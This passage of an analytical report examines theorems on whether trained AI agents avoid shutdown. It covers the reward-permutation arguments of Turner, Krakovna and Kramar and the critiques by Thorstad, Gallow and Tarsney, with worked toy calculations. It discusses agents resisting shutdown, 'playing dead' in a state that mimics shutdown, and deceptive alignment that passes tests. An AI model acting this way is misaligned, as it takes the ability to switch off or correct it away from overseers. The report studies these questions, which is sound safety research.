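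Turner and Tadepalli also apply retargetability to training itself, with the training reward as the parameter. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no change to the rewards outside that room could have made it leave. Suppose a better algorithm can explore the next three rooms, and training rewards the agent for getting a key in the first room and a sword farther on. If the reward for the key is larger, the trained agent may stay in the first room. If the two rewards are swapped, it leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms become more retargetable as they improve, because an algorithm is useful to the extent that engineers can direct it to different tasks.

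The permutations in this example change the reward that engineers supply. A finished agent's training reward is already settled, so conclusions about that agent require permuting the reward it learned instead.

### From reward functions in general to trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar apply Turner and Tadepalli's theorem to the set of training-consistent rewards. In their shutdown setting, an agent in an unvisited state has one action that is certain to lead to a terminal state, and all its other actions lead elsewhere. The three-room example is a small case of this. In general, the other actions might lead through long corridors to places where the agent can settle, or to loops it can travel forever.

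A *recurrent state* is a state to which some policy is certain to return. The discounted number of visits to such a state s, under a policy that goes there and keeps returning, is

V = expected sum over t = 1, 2, 3, … of γ^(t−1) × (1 if the agent is in s at step t, otherwise 0).

If the agent enters a room on its first step and never leaves, the room's visit count is V = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. If the agent returns only on every second step, V = 1/(1 − γ²), or about 5.3. The shutdown state has a visit count of 1 because the agent collects its reward once. Krakovna and Kramar prove that V grows without limit as γ approaches 1 for every recurrent state the agent can reach, so each has a visit count above 1 if discounting is weak enough.

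Suppose shutdown is optimal under some reward function. Let d be the shutdown reward and r the reward of a recurrent state with V above 1. Going to the recurrent state returns at least rV, so d ≥ rV > r. If we swap the two rewards and leave all others unchanged, shutting down returns r, while going to the recurrent state returns at least dV > d > r, so the agent avoids shutdown.

In the earlier three-room case with γ = 0.9, d = 12, a = 1 and b = c = 0, the agent shuts down.

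| Reward function | Shutdown returns | Best room returns | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 10 (room A) | shut down |
| Swap shutdown with A | 1 | 120 (room A) | enter A |
| Swap shutdown with B | 0 | 120 (room B) | enter B |
| Swap shutdown with C | 0 | 120 (room C) | enter C |

Each swap puts the largest reward in a different room, so the three results are always distinct. Reversing a swap recovers the original, so the same swap can't turn two different originals into the same result. Therefore, if n recurrent states have a visit count above 1, then in every orbit the reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least n to 1. At least n/(n + 1) of each orbit favours avoiding shutdown, or 3/4 for three rooms.

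Krakovna and Kramar do not mention ties, which Turner and Tadepalli's version of the bound counts as avoiding shutdown. If all rewards are zero, every choice returns 0 and swapping the rewards changes nothing, so an agent that breaks ties by shutting down would shut down for every reward function in the orbit. This exception matters little if rewards can take any value in a continuous range, because exact ties then have probability zero.

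The bound applies to each orbit separately, and there are infinitely many orbits. Krakovna and Kramar turn it into a probability by assuming that the reward is drawn uniformly from the training-compatible set. Taken literally, this is impossible if rewards have no upper limit, because no probability distribution is uniform over an unbounded range. But the argument only needs the members of each orbit to be equally likely. The overall probability is then a weighted average of the fraction of rewards in each orbit that favour avoiding shutdown, so if that fraction is at least 3/4 in every orbit, the probability is at least 3/4 too.

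### Working out the three rooms

When the rewards (0, 0, 0, 1) are permuted, the agent avoids shutdown in exactly 3 of the 4 cases. If the 1 is on shutdown, the agent shuts down for a return of 1. If the 1 is on one of the three rooms, the agent enters that room for a return of 1/(1 − γ). This is true at every discount factor, so the bound of 3/4 can't be improved without assuming something about the reward values.

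With the values (1, 2, 3, 4), whether the agent ever shuts down depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.2, a room returns 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times its reward. If shutdown's reward is 4, the best room has a reward of 3 and returns 3.75, so the agent shuts down. Otherwise, some room has a reward of 4 and returns 5, so the agent enters that room. Shutdown's reward is 4 in 6 of the 24 cases, because the other three values can be assigned to the three rooms in 6 ways. At γ = 0.9, the best room returns at least 30, so the agent never shuts down. The agent never shuts down at any γ above 0.25, the point where 3/(1 − γ) equals 4.

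In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent receives the shutdown state's reward at every later step, so the shutdown state is like a fourth room. The same 24 permutations then lead to shutdown in 6 cases and avoid it in 18, or 3/4, at every discount factor. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the share that avoids shutdown can exceed 3/4 only because the agent receives the shutdown reward just once.

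Distance works against the rooms. If the agent first reaches a room at step three, the first two terms of V are missing:

V = γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + … = γ²/(1 − γ).

This is above 1 when γ² + γ − 1 is positive, which requires γ > (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Below that value, swapping the rewards may not change the choice. At γ = 0.5, for example, V is 0.5. An agent that gets a reward of 4 for shutdown and 3 for the distant room shuts down. After the swap, the room is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 and shutdown is worth 3, so the agent still shuts down.

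The table compares rooms next to the agent with rooms at step three, for all 24 permutations of (1, 2, 3, 4). The places on the way to the distant rooms are worth 0 in every permutation.

| γ | V, adjacent room | Shuts down | V, room at step three | Shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 6 of 24 | 0.05 | 24 of 24 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 0 of 24 | 0.27 | 18 of 24 |
| 0.65 | 2.86 | 0 of 24 | 1.21 | 6 of 24 |
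| 0.9 | 10 | 0 of 24 | 8.1 | 0 of 24 |

A room at step ten qualifies only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.82. As γ rises, more distant rooms qualify and n grows. With two adjacent rooms and one at step three, the guaranteed minimum share is 2/3 when γ is below 0.618 and 3/4 when it is above. The table shows that the actual share can be much higher.

Whether shutdown is rewarded once or repeatedly matters more when all three rooms are at step three than in the original arrangement. Suppose the rewards (9, 9, 9, 10) are permuted across shutdown and the three rooms, with γ = 0.9. If shutdown is rewarded once, it returns at most 10, while the best room returns at least 8.1 × 9 = 72.9, so the agent avoids shutdown in all four cases. If the agent instead values being off at every later step, rather than the event of switching off, shutdown returns at least 90 and the best room at most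 81, so the agent shuts down in all four.

### What each step assumes

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions, each of which supports a different part of the argument.

| Assumption | Step that uses it | An example without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal | Predicting its choice by comparing returns | A robot that always turns left does so under every permutation |
| All training-consistent rewards are equally likely | Turning a share of each orbit into a probability | If training always puts the 1 in (0, 0, 0, 1) on shutdown, the agent always shuts down |
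| No reward is negative | Inferring that d is greater than r, and ignoring costs on the way to a room | With −1, −2, −3 and −4 at γ = 0.9, the agent shuts down in all 24 cases |
| States and actions are finite in number | Counting the members of an orbit | An infinite orbit has no simple share to count |
| Discounting is weak | Getting a visit count above 1 | With rooms at step three and γ = 0.4, the agent shuts down in 18 of 24 cases |
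| The agent cannot get from the new state to any training state | Making sure that every room in the count is unvisited | Swapping the shutdown reward with the mail room's could change what is optimal in training |

The first assumption has two parts. Krakovna and Kramar describe their agent's policy as optimal on the training data, but the swap argument also needs it to be optimal for the agent's learned reward in the new state. An agent could act optimally in training and still plan badly when it first encounters an off switch. Turner and Tadepalli's work on other decision rules suggests a way to relax this requirement, since a noisy or satisficing agent can also be retargetable, but some part of the agent must still respond to the rewards of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely for a trained agent's goals, and that training on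 a reward does not ensure that an agent optimises it elsewhere.

Of the six assumptions, only the equal-probability assumption links the mathematics to real training. Without it, the theorem still shows that reward functions favouring shutdown avoidance are more numerous in each orbit, but it gives no reason to expect training to find one of them.

The condition on training states is stricter than necessary. If the agent could get from the new state to a room it knew from training, the swaps involving that room would be unsafe, but the others would still work. The analyst could leave that room out of n and still have a bound, though a somewhat lower one. Paths from training states to the new state cause a more serious problem.

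### Does shuffling unvisited rewards preserve the training behaviour?

The proof needs every swapped reward function to be training-consistent. Krakovna and Kramar call this step trivial, because the rewards of unvisited states do not affect the rewards that the agent received in training. But those rewards can affect whether the training behaviour was optimal, as in the example of the untried stairwell door. The following counterexample is an original calculation, not a published result.

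The mail robot is in its corridor, with γ = 0.9, and going to the mail room returns 10. It could also open a door to the three-room choice, one step away, but it never did so in training. If one of the four options behind the door has a reward of v and everything else there has a reward of 0, opening the door returns 0.9 × 10v = 9v when that option is a room and 0.9v when it is shutdown. The robot's behaviour was optimal only if that return is at most 10.

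| v | Opening the door, v in a room | Opening the door, v on shutdown | Training-consistent permutations | Of these, avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 45 | 4.5 | 1 of 4 | 0 |
| 12 | 108 | 10.8 | 0 of 4 | – |

The theorem's conclusion holds for v = 1 but fails for any v between about 1.1 and 11.1, including v = 5. In that range, the only one of these four reward functions that fits the training record is the one that favours shutdown, because a robot rewarded for being in one of the rooms would have gone there. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption about training states does not prevent this failure, since the door opens in only one direction, so the robot still can't get back to the corridor.

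The paper defines a training-consistent reward as one for which the agent's action has the highest "expected reward", which could mean the immediate reward alone. If so, rewards in the rooms wouldn't affect which action is best, because the rooms are two steps away. But the state just behind the door is also unvisited, and moving a high reward there would still make it a mistake to leave the door shut.

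The problem disappears if the rewards behind the door are small enough. If no unvisited state has a reward above the mail room's 1, no route through the door can return more than 10, so every permutation remains consistent with training. The problem also disappears if the agent has tried every action in every visited state often enough to see each possible result. Then no action leads from a visited state to an unvisited one, so rewards in unvisited states can't affect what was optimal in training and can be permuted freely.

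After full exploration, the agent can reach a new state only if someone puts it there or changes the environment. In CoinRun, for example, the coin's position is part of the level, and the agent can't move it during training. An off switch that the agent could have reached during training, but never did, is a different case, because the agent's choice to stay away is already evidence about the rewards that follow shutdown.

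## How far does the shutdown prediction move with the prior?

Suppose no path led from training to the three rooms or the off switch, so every assignment of rewards to them is training-consistent. By Krakovna and Kramar's bound, the probability of avoiding shutdown is then at least 3/4 if no reward is negative and all rearrangements of the same values are equally likely. Dropping either condition allows almost any probability between 0 and 1. Except where a source is named, the probabilities below are this report's own calculations. They show what each prior implies but don't establish which prior is right.

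### The sign of the rewards

Suppose the rewards of the three rooms and of shutdown are drawn independently and uniformly from some interval. At γ = 0.9, a room returns ten times its reward and shutdown returns its reward once. If the shutdown reward is x, the agent shuts down when every room's reward is below x/10.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a single room's reward is below x/10 with probability x/10, and all three are with probability (x/10)³. Averaging over x gives the probability of shutdown:

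∫₀¹ (x/10)³ dx = 1/4000 = 0.025%.

When they lie between −1 and 1, a room's reward is below x/10 with probability (1 + x/10)/2, and the average is

½ ∫₋₁¹ [(1 + x/10)/2]³ dx = (10/64)(1.1⁴ − 0.9⁴) = 12.6%.

When they lie between −1 and 0, the same step gives

∫₋₁⁰ (1 + x/10)³ dx = (10/4)(1 − 0.9⁴) = 86.0%.

A room multiplies losses as well as gains by ten. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes one loss by shutting down and a loss at every step by staying on. If rewards can have either sign, the agent shuts down roughly when all three rooms are negative, which has probability 1/8. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) cites an extreme negative-reward design by Jarryd Martin and colleagues. The agent in that design gets a negative reward everywhere except in an inescapable "death" state, where it gets zero, and it heads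 for that state at once if it can.

Krakovna and Kramar need weak discounting for their result, but here it strengthens the opposite result. For rewards between −1 and 0, the integral simplifies to the average of 1, γ, γ² and γ³, which is 86% at γ = 0.9 and 98.5% at γ = 0.99.

Adding rooms lowers the probability of shutdown under all three priors, but at very different speeds.

| Rooms | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
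|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.025% | 12.6% | 86% |
| 10 | 1 in 110 billion | 0.11% | 62% |
| 30 | negligible | negligible | 31% |
| 100 | negligible | negligible | 9.9% |

In the last column, where rewards are negative, staying in a room is better than shutting down only if ten times the room's loss is smaller than the single loss from shutting down. Adding rooms makes it more likely that one of them qualifies, but shutdown remains the more likely choice until there are 16. Three rooms are therefore far too few to outweigh the effect of negative rewards.

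The prediction can change even if the prior still allows some positive rewards. If the interval stays one unit wide and slides down from [0, 1], the probability of shutdown with three rooms passes 50% when about 82% of the interval lies below zero. Sliding the interval shifts every reward by the same constant. Training data cannot detect this shift, discussed earlier under ambiguity, if every run has the same length.

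These results depend on the agent receiving the shutdown reward only once. If the agent receives it at every step after shutdown, the off state is equivalent to a fourth room, and the probability of shutdown is 25% for all three intervals and every discount factor.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to define what it means to know nothing about an agent's goals. He requires the prior to be *symmetric*, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes leaves the probability unchanged, and *regular*, meaning that it rules out no region of possible utility functions. His agent attaches a utility to each final outcome, so adding a constant to every outcome never changes a choice, and he can confine utilities to the range from 0 to 1 without losing anything. If there are four outcomes, any symmetric prior that makes ties impossible gives each one a 25%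 chance of being the best.

The three priors in the table are also symmetric over the four rewards, yet their predictions for the three-room example differ by a factor of more than 3,000. Symmetry determines the prediction only once the analyst has decided what the agent's values attach to. The earlier power-seeking theorems assume a discounted sum of separate rewards, which Tarsney counts as a limitation, and the prediction in the three-room example depends heavily on that assumption.

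### How many states is shutdown?

Thorstad's Dreamland problem replaces the off state with a network of harmless states, which changes the number of states without changing the values. Suppose the agent can enter Dreamland at any of its m states and stay there, and that the rewards of all m + 3 states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to be the best, so the agent chooses Dreamland with probability m/(m + 3).

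| Dream states | Probability of choosing Dreamland |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 9 | 75% |
| 27 | 90% |
| 297 | 99% |

The first row, with one dream state, is already a large change from the original example. In a dream state, the agent idles forever instead of switching off and collects a reward at every step. With rewards from 0 to 1, replacing the off state with one dream state raises the probability from 0.025% to 25%. With rewards from −1 to 0, the same replacement lowers it from 86% to 25%, and engineers would need 19 dream states to get back above 86%.

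If a sophisticated agent would value all the dream states alike, as Thorstad is inclined to think, the calculation should include only one reward draw for all of Dreamland. The probability is then 25% whether there are 3 dream states or 3 million. If the agent instead distinguishes k kinds of dream state and values each independently, the probability is k/(k + 3).

The prediction also depends on how many places in the same building the agent values independently, and a map of which states lead to which doesn't contain that number. Suppose we restore the original off state, which gives its reward once, and the agent regards the three rooms as interchangeable, so that they share one reward. The probabilities of shutdown are then 5%, 50% and 95%, as for a single room in the earlier table. If the analyst had instead described each room as ten separate spots where the agent could settle, each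 with its own reward, there would be thirty spots in place of three rooms, and the probability of shutdown would fall from 86% to 31% even with rewards from −1 to 0.

### Choices now, choices later and chance

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts from randomly drawn desires but asks a different question. His imaginary superintelligence, Sia, assigns a number to every way the world could turn out and picks the act with the highest expected value. An act counts as favoured if Sia chooses it with probability above 1/n, where n is the number of available acts. Gallow calls this a weak test because an act can pass it and still be unlikely.

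Even so, he finds only three biases. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, acquiring resources or improving her own intelligence, all of which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had listed as useful for almost any goal.

Much of the apparent conflict with the three-quarters result comes from how each approach groups the options. In the three-room example with a permanently rewarded off state, the agent has four acts and chooses each with probability 1/4. Shutdown gets exactly 1/n, so by Gallow's test there is no bias against it. The 3/4 figure is the combined probability of the three rooms. If the rooms are instead behind a lobby, the agent first chooses between shutting down and entering the lobby, and picks a room afterwards. With negligible discounting, it enters the lobby with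 probability close to 3/4. This is well above the 1/2 that Gallow's test sets for two acts, and it is an example of Gallow's bias towards having more choices later.

His bias against chance can favour shutdown. Suppose shutdown has a certain result, while two other actions each lead to one of two rooms with equal probability. The four rooms are all different, and the agent receives the reward of the state it reaches at every later step. Draw the five rewards uniformly between 0 and 1. If the agent could pick its room, it would shut down one time in five. But each random action is worth the average of two rewards, and these averages cluster around one half, so they are less likely to beat a high shutdown reward. The agent shuts down with probability 23/60, or about 38%, and takes each of the random actions about 31% of the time. Adding rooms that the agent can't steer towards does not make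 it more likely to stay on.

The two biases can therefore conflict in a single decision. In his draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow writes that one bias favors an act that leads to more choices, because more contingency plans begin with it, while the other disfavors the act, because it leaves more to chance. He has no view on which is usually stronger. He thinks anyone who objects to his results should object to how he spreads probability over desires and say which distribution to use instead.

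Much of Gallow's paper criticizes the inference from "power would help this agent" to "this agent will pursue power". He writes that being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a Sia whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to amass resources first. He also proves that whenever two acts in a one-off decision have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each of them. This rules out any claim about what all agents will do, so how likely an agent is to pursue power depends on the prior.

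Tarsney reads Gallow's and Thorstad's arguments as mainly finding a lack of support for the idea that agents seek power by default, rather than showing that it is false. His own view is between theirs and that of the idea's defenders. He thinks power is useful for most goals in a sense he can make precise, but that we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing something about its goals. He expects the ranking to be more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

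### Simplicity

The priors so far treat the rearrangements of a reward function alike, but a *simplicity prior* gives more weight to reward functions that short computer programs can calculate. Each extra bit (binary digit) of length halves a program's contribution to the weight. A reward function that rewards shutdown might therefore get more or less weight than one that rewards room A, depending on which is easier to write as a program.

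Turner has proved a lower bound for this case. It applies where his theorems with colleagues do, in environments where one action closes off options and another keeps more of them open. Let P(close) be the prior probability of the reward functions that favour closing off options, for instance by shutting down, and P(open) the probability of those that strictly favour keeping them open. Then, for some constant C that he describes as reasonably small,

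P(open) ≥ 2^(−C) × P(close).

The proof has three steps. First, in these environments, some permutation of the states turns every reward function that favours closing options into one that favours keeping them open, and a short program can find it by checking every permutation. Second, adding this search to any program that calculates a reward function of the closing kind, along with an instruction to rearrange the rewards accordingly, makes the program C bits longer and gives a reward function of the open kind. The new function's weight is therefore at least 2^(−C) times the original's. Third, different original functions give different new ones, so adding up the weights counts none of them twice.

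The bound rules out the possibility that every reasonably simple reward function is safe, but it is a very weak forecast. If ties have no weight, P(open) is at least 1/(1 + 2^C). That is about 0.1% with C = 10, and less than one in 10³⁰ with C = 100, the length of about a dozen characters of ordinary text. Turner thinks the true figure is much higher, because the proof uses only one permutation although many would work, and leaves out simple reward functions that already favour open options. But he could not prove a bound of one half, since a programming language might make reward functions that favour closing off options especially short to express.

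The three-room example shows how much the language matters. With the values (0, 0, 0, 1), suppose the shortest program that puts the 1 on shutdown is b bits shorter than the shortest one that puts it on any given room. If we count only these shortest programs, the probability of shutdown is 1/(1 + 3 × 2^(−b)).

| Bits saved by rewarding shutdown | Probability of shutdown |
|---|---|
| −5 | 1.0% |
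| −2 | 7.7% |
| 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 5 | 91% |
| 10 | 99.7% |

With n rooms, the 3 in the formula becomes n, so one bit offsets a doubling of the number of rooms, and ten bits are enough to offset a thousandfold increase. The prediction would differ between a language with a short name for the off state and long coordinates for each room and a language with the opposite arrangement.

The problem of signs also arises again with the simplest reward functions. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. A reward of 1 in every state takes a very short program and makes the agent enter a room, for a return of 10 rather than the 1 it would get by shutting down. A reward of −1 in every state takes one more symbol and makes the agent shut down, for a return of −1 rather than −10. Permuting the states changes neither function, so counting permutations can't show how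 the prior divides between them.

By 2024 Turner no longer endorsed the broader speculation he had published with the bound. His example was deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to conceal a different goal. He had suggested that his symmetry arguments might explain why deceptive alignment is prevalent, but he now says no one knows that it is. He stands by the technical explanations, but thinks it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals.

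### Features that also occurred in training

A real network responds to features of its situation, such as whether there is mail in the room, rather than learning a separate reward value for each state. Many of those features also occur in training. If the learned reward depends on them, training restricts the reward even in states the agent has never visited.

If the mail robot's reward is w for any state with mail in it and 0 for any other, then w is positive, because the robot went to the mail in training. When it faces the three rooms with mail only in room A, it enters A. The theorem's proof would swap A's reward with the off state's, but no value of w rewards an off state without mail while giving 0 to a room with mail. The swapped reward function is therefore outside the set of candidates, as are those that swap A's reward with B's or C's. Krakovna and Kramar's definition of an orbit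 includes only the permutations that stay inside that set, so here the orbit has one member. Turner lists the same problem among the limits of his own results, since most permutations of a feature-based reward may favour power but need not be expressible in terms of the features.

In this example, the robot avoids shutdown with probability 1, so the proof's conclusion is true even though the proof fails. With a different feature, the conclusion can also be false.

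Suppose the robot gets w for each step with mail and a one-off reward u for carrying out an operator's instruction. In training, an operator once told it to leave the mail room for k steps. It obeyed, giving up mail worth w(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(k−1)) = 10w(1 − 0.9^k), which was optimal only if u was at least that much. In the new state, an operator tells it to shut down while room A has mail. Shutting down is worth u and room A is worth 10w, so the robot complies if u is more than 10w.

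An analyst who initially treats every ratio u/w between 0 and 20 as equally likely gives shutdown a probability of 50%. The training record rules out the lower end of that range.

| Steps the robot gave up in training | Lowest ratio u/w that fits | Probability of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 55% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 63% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 74% |
| 22 | 9.0 | 91% |

The robot has never seen the off switch, but its training is evidence about how it will respond, because obeying earns the same reward u in the mail room and at the switch. Longer interruptions in training push the probability that it obeys the switch towards 100%, though no finite interruption makes this certain, since a robot that shuts down loses all its future mail. The prior still matters, because an analyst who allowed ratios up to 200 would have started at 95%.

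The whole calculation assumes that the robot learned the feature "carrying out an instruction". If it learned only to obey instructions to leave a room, and its reward does not depend on obeying instructions to switch off, the training record again provides no evidence about how it will respond to shutdown.

### What compliant tests can show

Engineers can also test an agent in new situations before they rely on it, but whether those tests are evidence about the next situation again depends on the prior. If the rewards in each new situation are unrelated to the rewards in the others, and each situation gives a 25% chance of complying with shutdown, then the agent has a 25% chance of complying in the next one whether it has complied in five earlier tests or a hundred.

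Now reserve 1% of the prior for a *compliance reward*, one that favours complying with shutdown in every situation. The remaining 99% stays on unrelated rewards. The compliance reward predicts five compliant tests with certainty, and unrelated rewards produce them with probability 0.25⁵ = 1/1024. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the compliance reward after five such tests is

0.01/(0.01 + 0.99/1024) = 91%.

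| Compliant tests so far | Probability of the compliance reward | Probability of complying next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 26% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 28% |
| 2 | 14% | 35% |
| 3 | 39% | 54% |
| 4 | 72% | 79% |
| 5 | 91% | 93% |

Even if the prior is almost entirely the theorem's, a small weight on a reward that carries over between situations is enough to predict compliance after a few tests without a refusal. One refusal would reduce the probability of the compliance reward to zero and return the prediction to 25%.

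The tests are informative here because unrelated rewards lead to compliance only 25% of the time. Using the figures for the three intervals of rewards instead changes how informative the tests are. With rewards from 0 to 1, unrelated rewards produce compliance only 0.025% of the time, and a single compliant test raises the probability of the compliance reward from 1% to 98%. With rewards from −1 to 0, unrelated rewards produce compliance 86% of the time, and five compliant tests raise that probability from 1% to only 2.1%.

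No number of tests can separate the compliance reward from a rival that predicts the same test results. Suppose the rival favours compliance in every situation the engineers can stage but favours avoiding shutdown in real use, and each of the two rewards has a prior probability of 0.5%. After five compliant tests, each has a probability of 46%, and the probability that the agent complies in real use is 48%. After a thousand tests, the probability of compliance is 50%. If the rival had started out three times as probable as the compliance reward, the probability of compliance would approach 25%, the same as under the unrelated rewards.

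### Similar situations instead of unrelated ones

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the new situation shares no states with training. In later work, Gunter and colleagues, including Krakovna, take the opposite case and ask whether an agent known to shut down in one environment still shuts down in a slightly different one.

The measure of how different two environments are starts with the distance between two states. This distance is a weighted sum of the difference in their immediate rewards and the distance between the states they lead to, under whichever action makes the sum largest. Suppose the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. Two rooms that give rewards of 1 and 1.2 forever are then at a distance D that satisfies D = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9D, so D = 0.2. Two environments are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other.

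They call an environment safe if every policy whose value is less than ε below optimal reaches a shutdown state within N steps on average. They prove that in any environment close enough to a safe one, every policy less than ε/2 below optimal shuts down within N + 1 steps on average, provided that no other state closely resembles shutdown.

The three-room example shows why. With rewards of 12 for shutdown, 1 for room A and 0 for the others, the agent shuts down because that is worth 12 in total, while staying in room A is worth 10. Shutting down is still better if the new environment raises room A's reward by less than 0.2. The swap in Krakovna and Kramar's proof makes a far larger change, turning a room that gives 1 forever into one that gives 12 forever, a distance of 11 by the measure above. The theorems are consistent because the later one excludes, by assumption, the reward functions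 that the earlier one counts.

Gunter and colleagues show that the condition about lookalike states is necessary. They add a state that is almost indistinguishable from shutdown, except that an action there gives the agent a small chance of waking up at each step, say one in a thousand. They then redirect every path that led to shutdown to the new state. By their measure this hardly changes the environment, but nearly optimal policies now never shut down. Instead, the agent goes to the lookalike state, stays for about a thousand steps, and returns to what it was doing. The paper calls this "playing dead", after similar behaviour that researchers have seen in digital organisms in evolution experiments.

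This theorem requires knowing the agent's reward function, so it does not cover an agent that has learned a different goal from the intended one. A second theorem, meant to cover language models, does not use a reward function. It takes the model's behaviour as given and assumes only that small changes in the model's internal representation of a text cause small changes in its next-word probabilities. Under that assumption, the probability that the model eventually shuts down can fall only gradually as its inputs and surroundings change.

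The guaranteed rate is often too generous to be of use. For small enough changes, the drop in that probability is less than the size of the change multiplied by

[1/(1 − λ)] × [1 + 1/(1 − λ)] × (the number of shutdown states),

where λ measures how slowly the agent moves towards shutdown. If there is one shutdown state and one other state, λ is simply the chance of staying put at each step. At λ = 0.5 the multiplier is 6. At λ = 0.99, where the agent takes 100 steps on average to shut down, it is 10,100. To guarantee that the probability of shutdown falls by no more than ten percentage points, the change would have to be smaller than about 0.00001 on the theorem's scale. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to matter in practice.

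Their definition of safety is also lenient. An agent that resists shutdown for a long time and then gives in counts as safe. So does one with a one-in-a-million chance of switching off at each step, whatever else it does, because it will shut down eventually.

It is also hard to keep the two environments similar. Engineers can try to make deployment inputs resemble test inputs, but a more capable model is better at telling them apart, and Gunter and colleagues expect its internal representations of the two to move further apart as a result. They note that engineers can at least measure that distance directly.

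## Is it reasonable to treat training-consistent rewards as equally likely?

When engineers cannot keep a new situation similar to the ones they tested, they have to ask how likely training was to produce each of the rewards consistent with it. Krakovna and Kramar assume these rewards are equally likely, which they call a simplification and do not argue for. Their critics accept the mathematics but dispute this assumption.

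The conclusion does not require training-consistent rewards to be equally likely. Suppose that no reward function favouring shutdown is more than w times as likely as any of the n counterparts that the swaps produce from it. Since no two of these reward functions share a counterpart, the rewards that favour avoiding shutdown are together at least n/w times as likely as those that favour shutdown. The probability of avoiding shutdown is therefore at least n/(n + w).

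| Largest bias towards shutdown, w | Minimum probability of avoidance, 3 rooms | Minimum, 100 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal probability) | 75% | 99% |
| 3 | 50% | 97% |
| 10 | 23% | 91% |
| 100 | 3% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9% |

A critic therefore needs a reason to think that training favours shutdown by a factor that grows at least as fast as the number of alternatives. Pointing out that real training makes some rewards more likely than others is not enough.

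### Features carried over from training

Thorstad gives a reason of this kind. If you came across a pet albino snake that no one was watching, you would walk away rather than steal it, even if you had never faced that choice before. If someone pointed out that you could also kill the snake or scare children with it, you would be hardly any less likely to walk away, because what you have learned about theft and cruelty covers those options too. Under the equal-probability assumption, an artificial agent would have at most a one in two chance of walking away if stealing were the only alternative, and at most a one in four chance if it could also kill the snake or scare children with it.

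Thorstad considers this assumption increasingly at odds with the scientific consensus about leading AI systems. These systems learn to represent features of situations, such as what a snake is and what counts as theft, and apply them to new cases with high though imperfect reliability. A model that leaves garden snakes alone will probably leave albino ones alone too. Similarly, an agent that has never received a shutdown request may infer from its experience that it should honour one. He expects the details of the request to matter, so that an urgent request with good reasons is more likely to succeed than a bare announcement mid-task.

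If he is right, w grows with n. An aversion to theft and cruelty counts against every bad option, including any added later, so adding options does not make misbehaviour more likely.

But learned features can also be ambiguous. Suppose the owner was nearby whenever the agent declined to steal an animal in training. The agent's record fits an aversion to theft and an aversion to theft in front of witnesses equally well. Under either candidate, the snake's colour makes no difference, as Thorstad expects. But if the owner is absent and the agent would otherwise like to have the snake, it walks away under the first candidate and steals the snake under the second. An analyst who gives the two candidates equal weight predicts a 50% chance of walking away, however many other crimes are possible. Feature learning has therefore removed the dependence on the number of options, but not the underdetermination.

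A model can also understand a feature without caring about it. In his companion paper, Thorstad describes asking GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence of what it would do when carrying out a real task.

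In the same paper, Thorstad questions whether rearranged values are relevant to any actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four acts, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. He denies that this makes him lucky to have turned out as he did. Some people may have had such values, but he would not easily have acquired them from a slightly different upbringing. He thinks the same holds for an agent with a significant, if imperfect, ability to learn values and a reasonably good training environment.

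This argument works better against Turner and colleagues' original theorem than against Krakovna and Kramar. The original theorem permutes rewards without representing training, while Krakovna and Kramar hold fixed whatever training has determined and permute only the rest. Experience with robbery and its consequences would count as training in their model. To apply the old-lady argument to them, Thorstad also needs his claim about features, that experience in familiar states determines a good deal about unfamiliar ones.

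### If shutdown requests are rare in training

Thorstad concedes that current training may include little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and that including more of both would improve safety. He adds that the theorem does not support this concern, because it contains no information about how far a shutdown request is from ordinary training.

He is right about the theorem. But if shutdown requests are rare, an analyst has less reason to be confident that a feature learned elsewhere will apply to them. We can represent this with a probability q that the agent treats shutdown as one more instruction, in which case it complies 95% of the time. Otherwise, its rewards in the new state are unrelated to anything in training, and it avoids shutdown 75% of the time.

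| Probability q that instruction-following carries over | Probability of avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 19% |
| 95% | 8.5% |

Krakovna and Kramar's assumption matches the top row of the table, and Thorstad's view falls somewhere near the bottom. Training that includes shutdown requests should move an agent down the table. We can only learn how far down a given agent already is from evidence about how such agents generalise.

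### Probable and predictive

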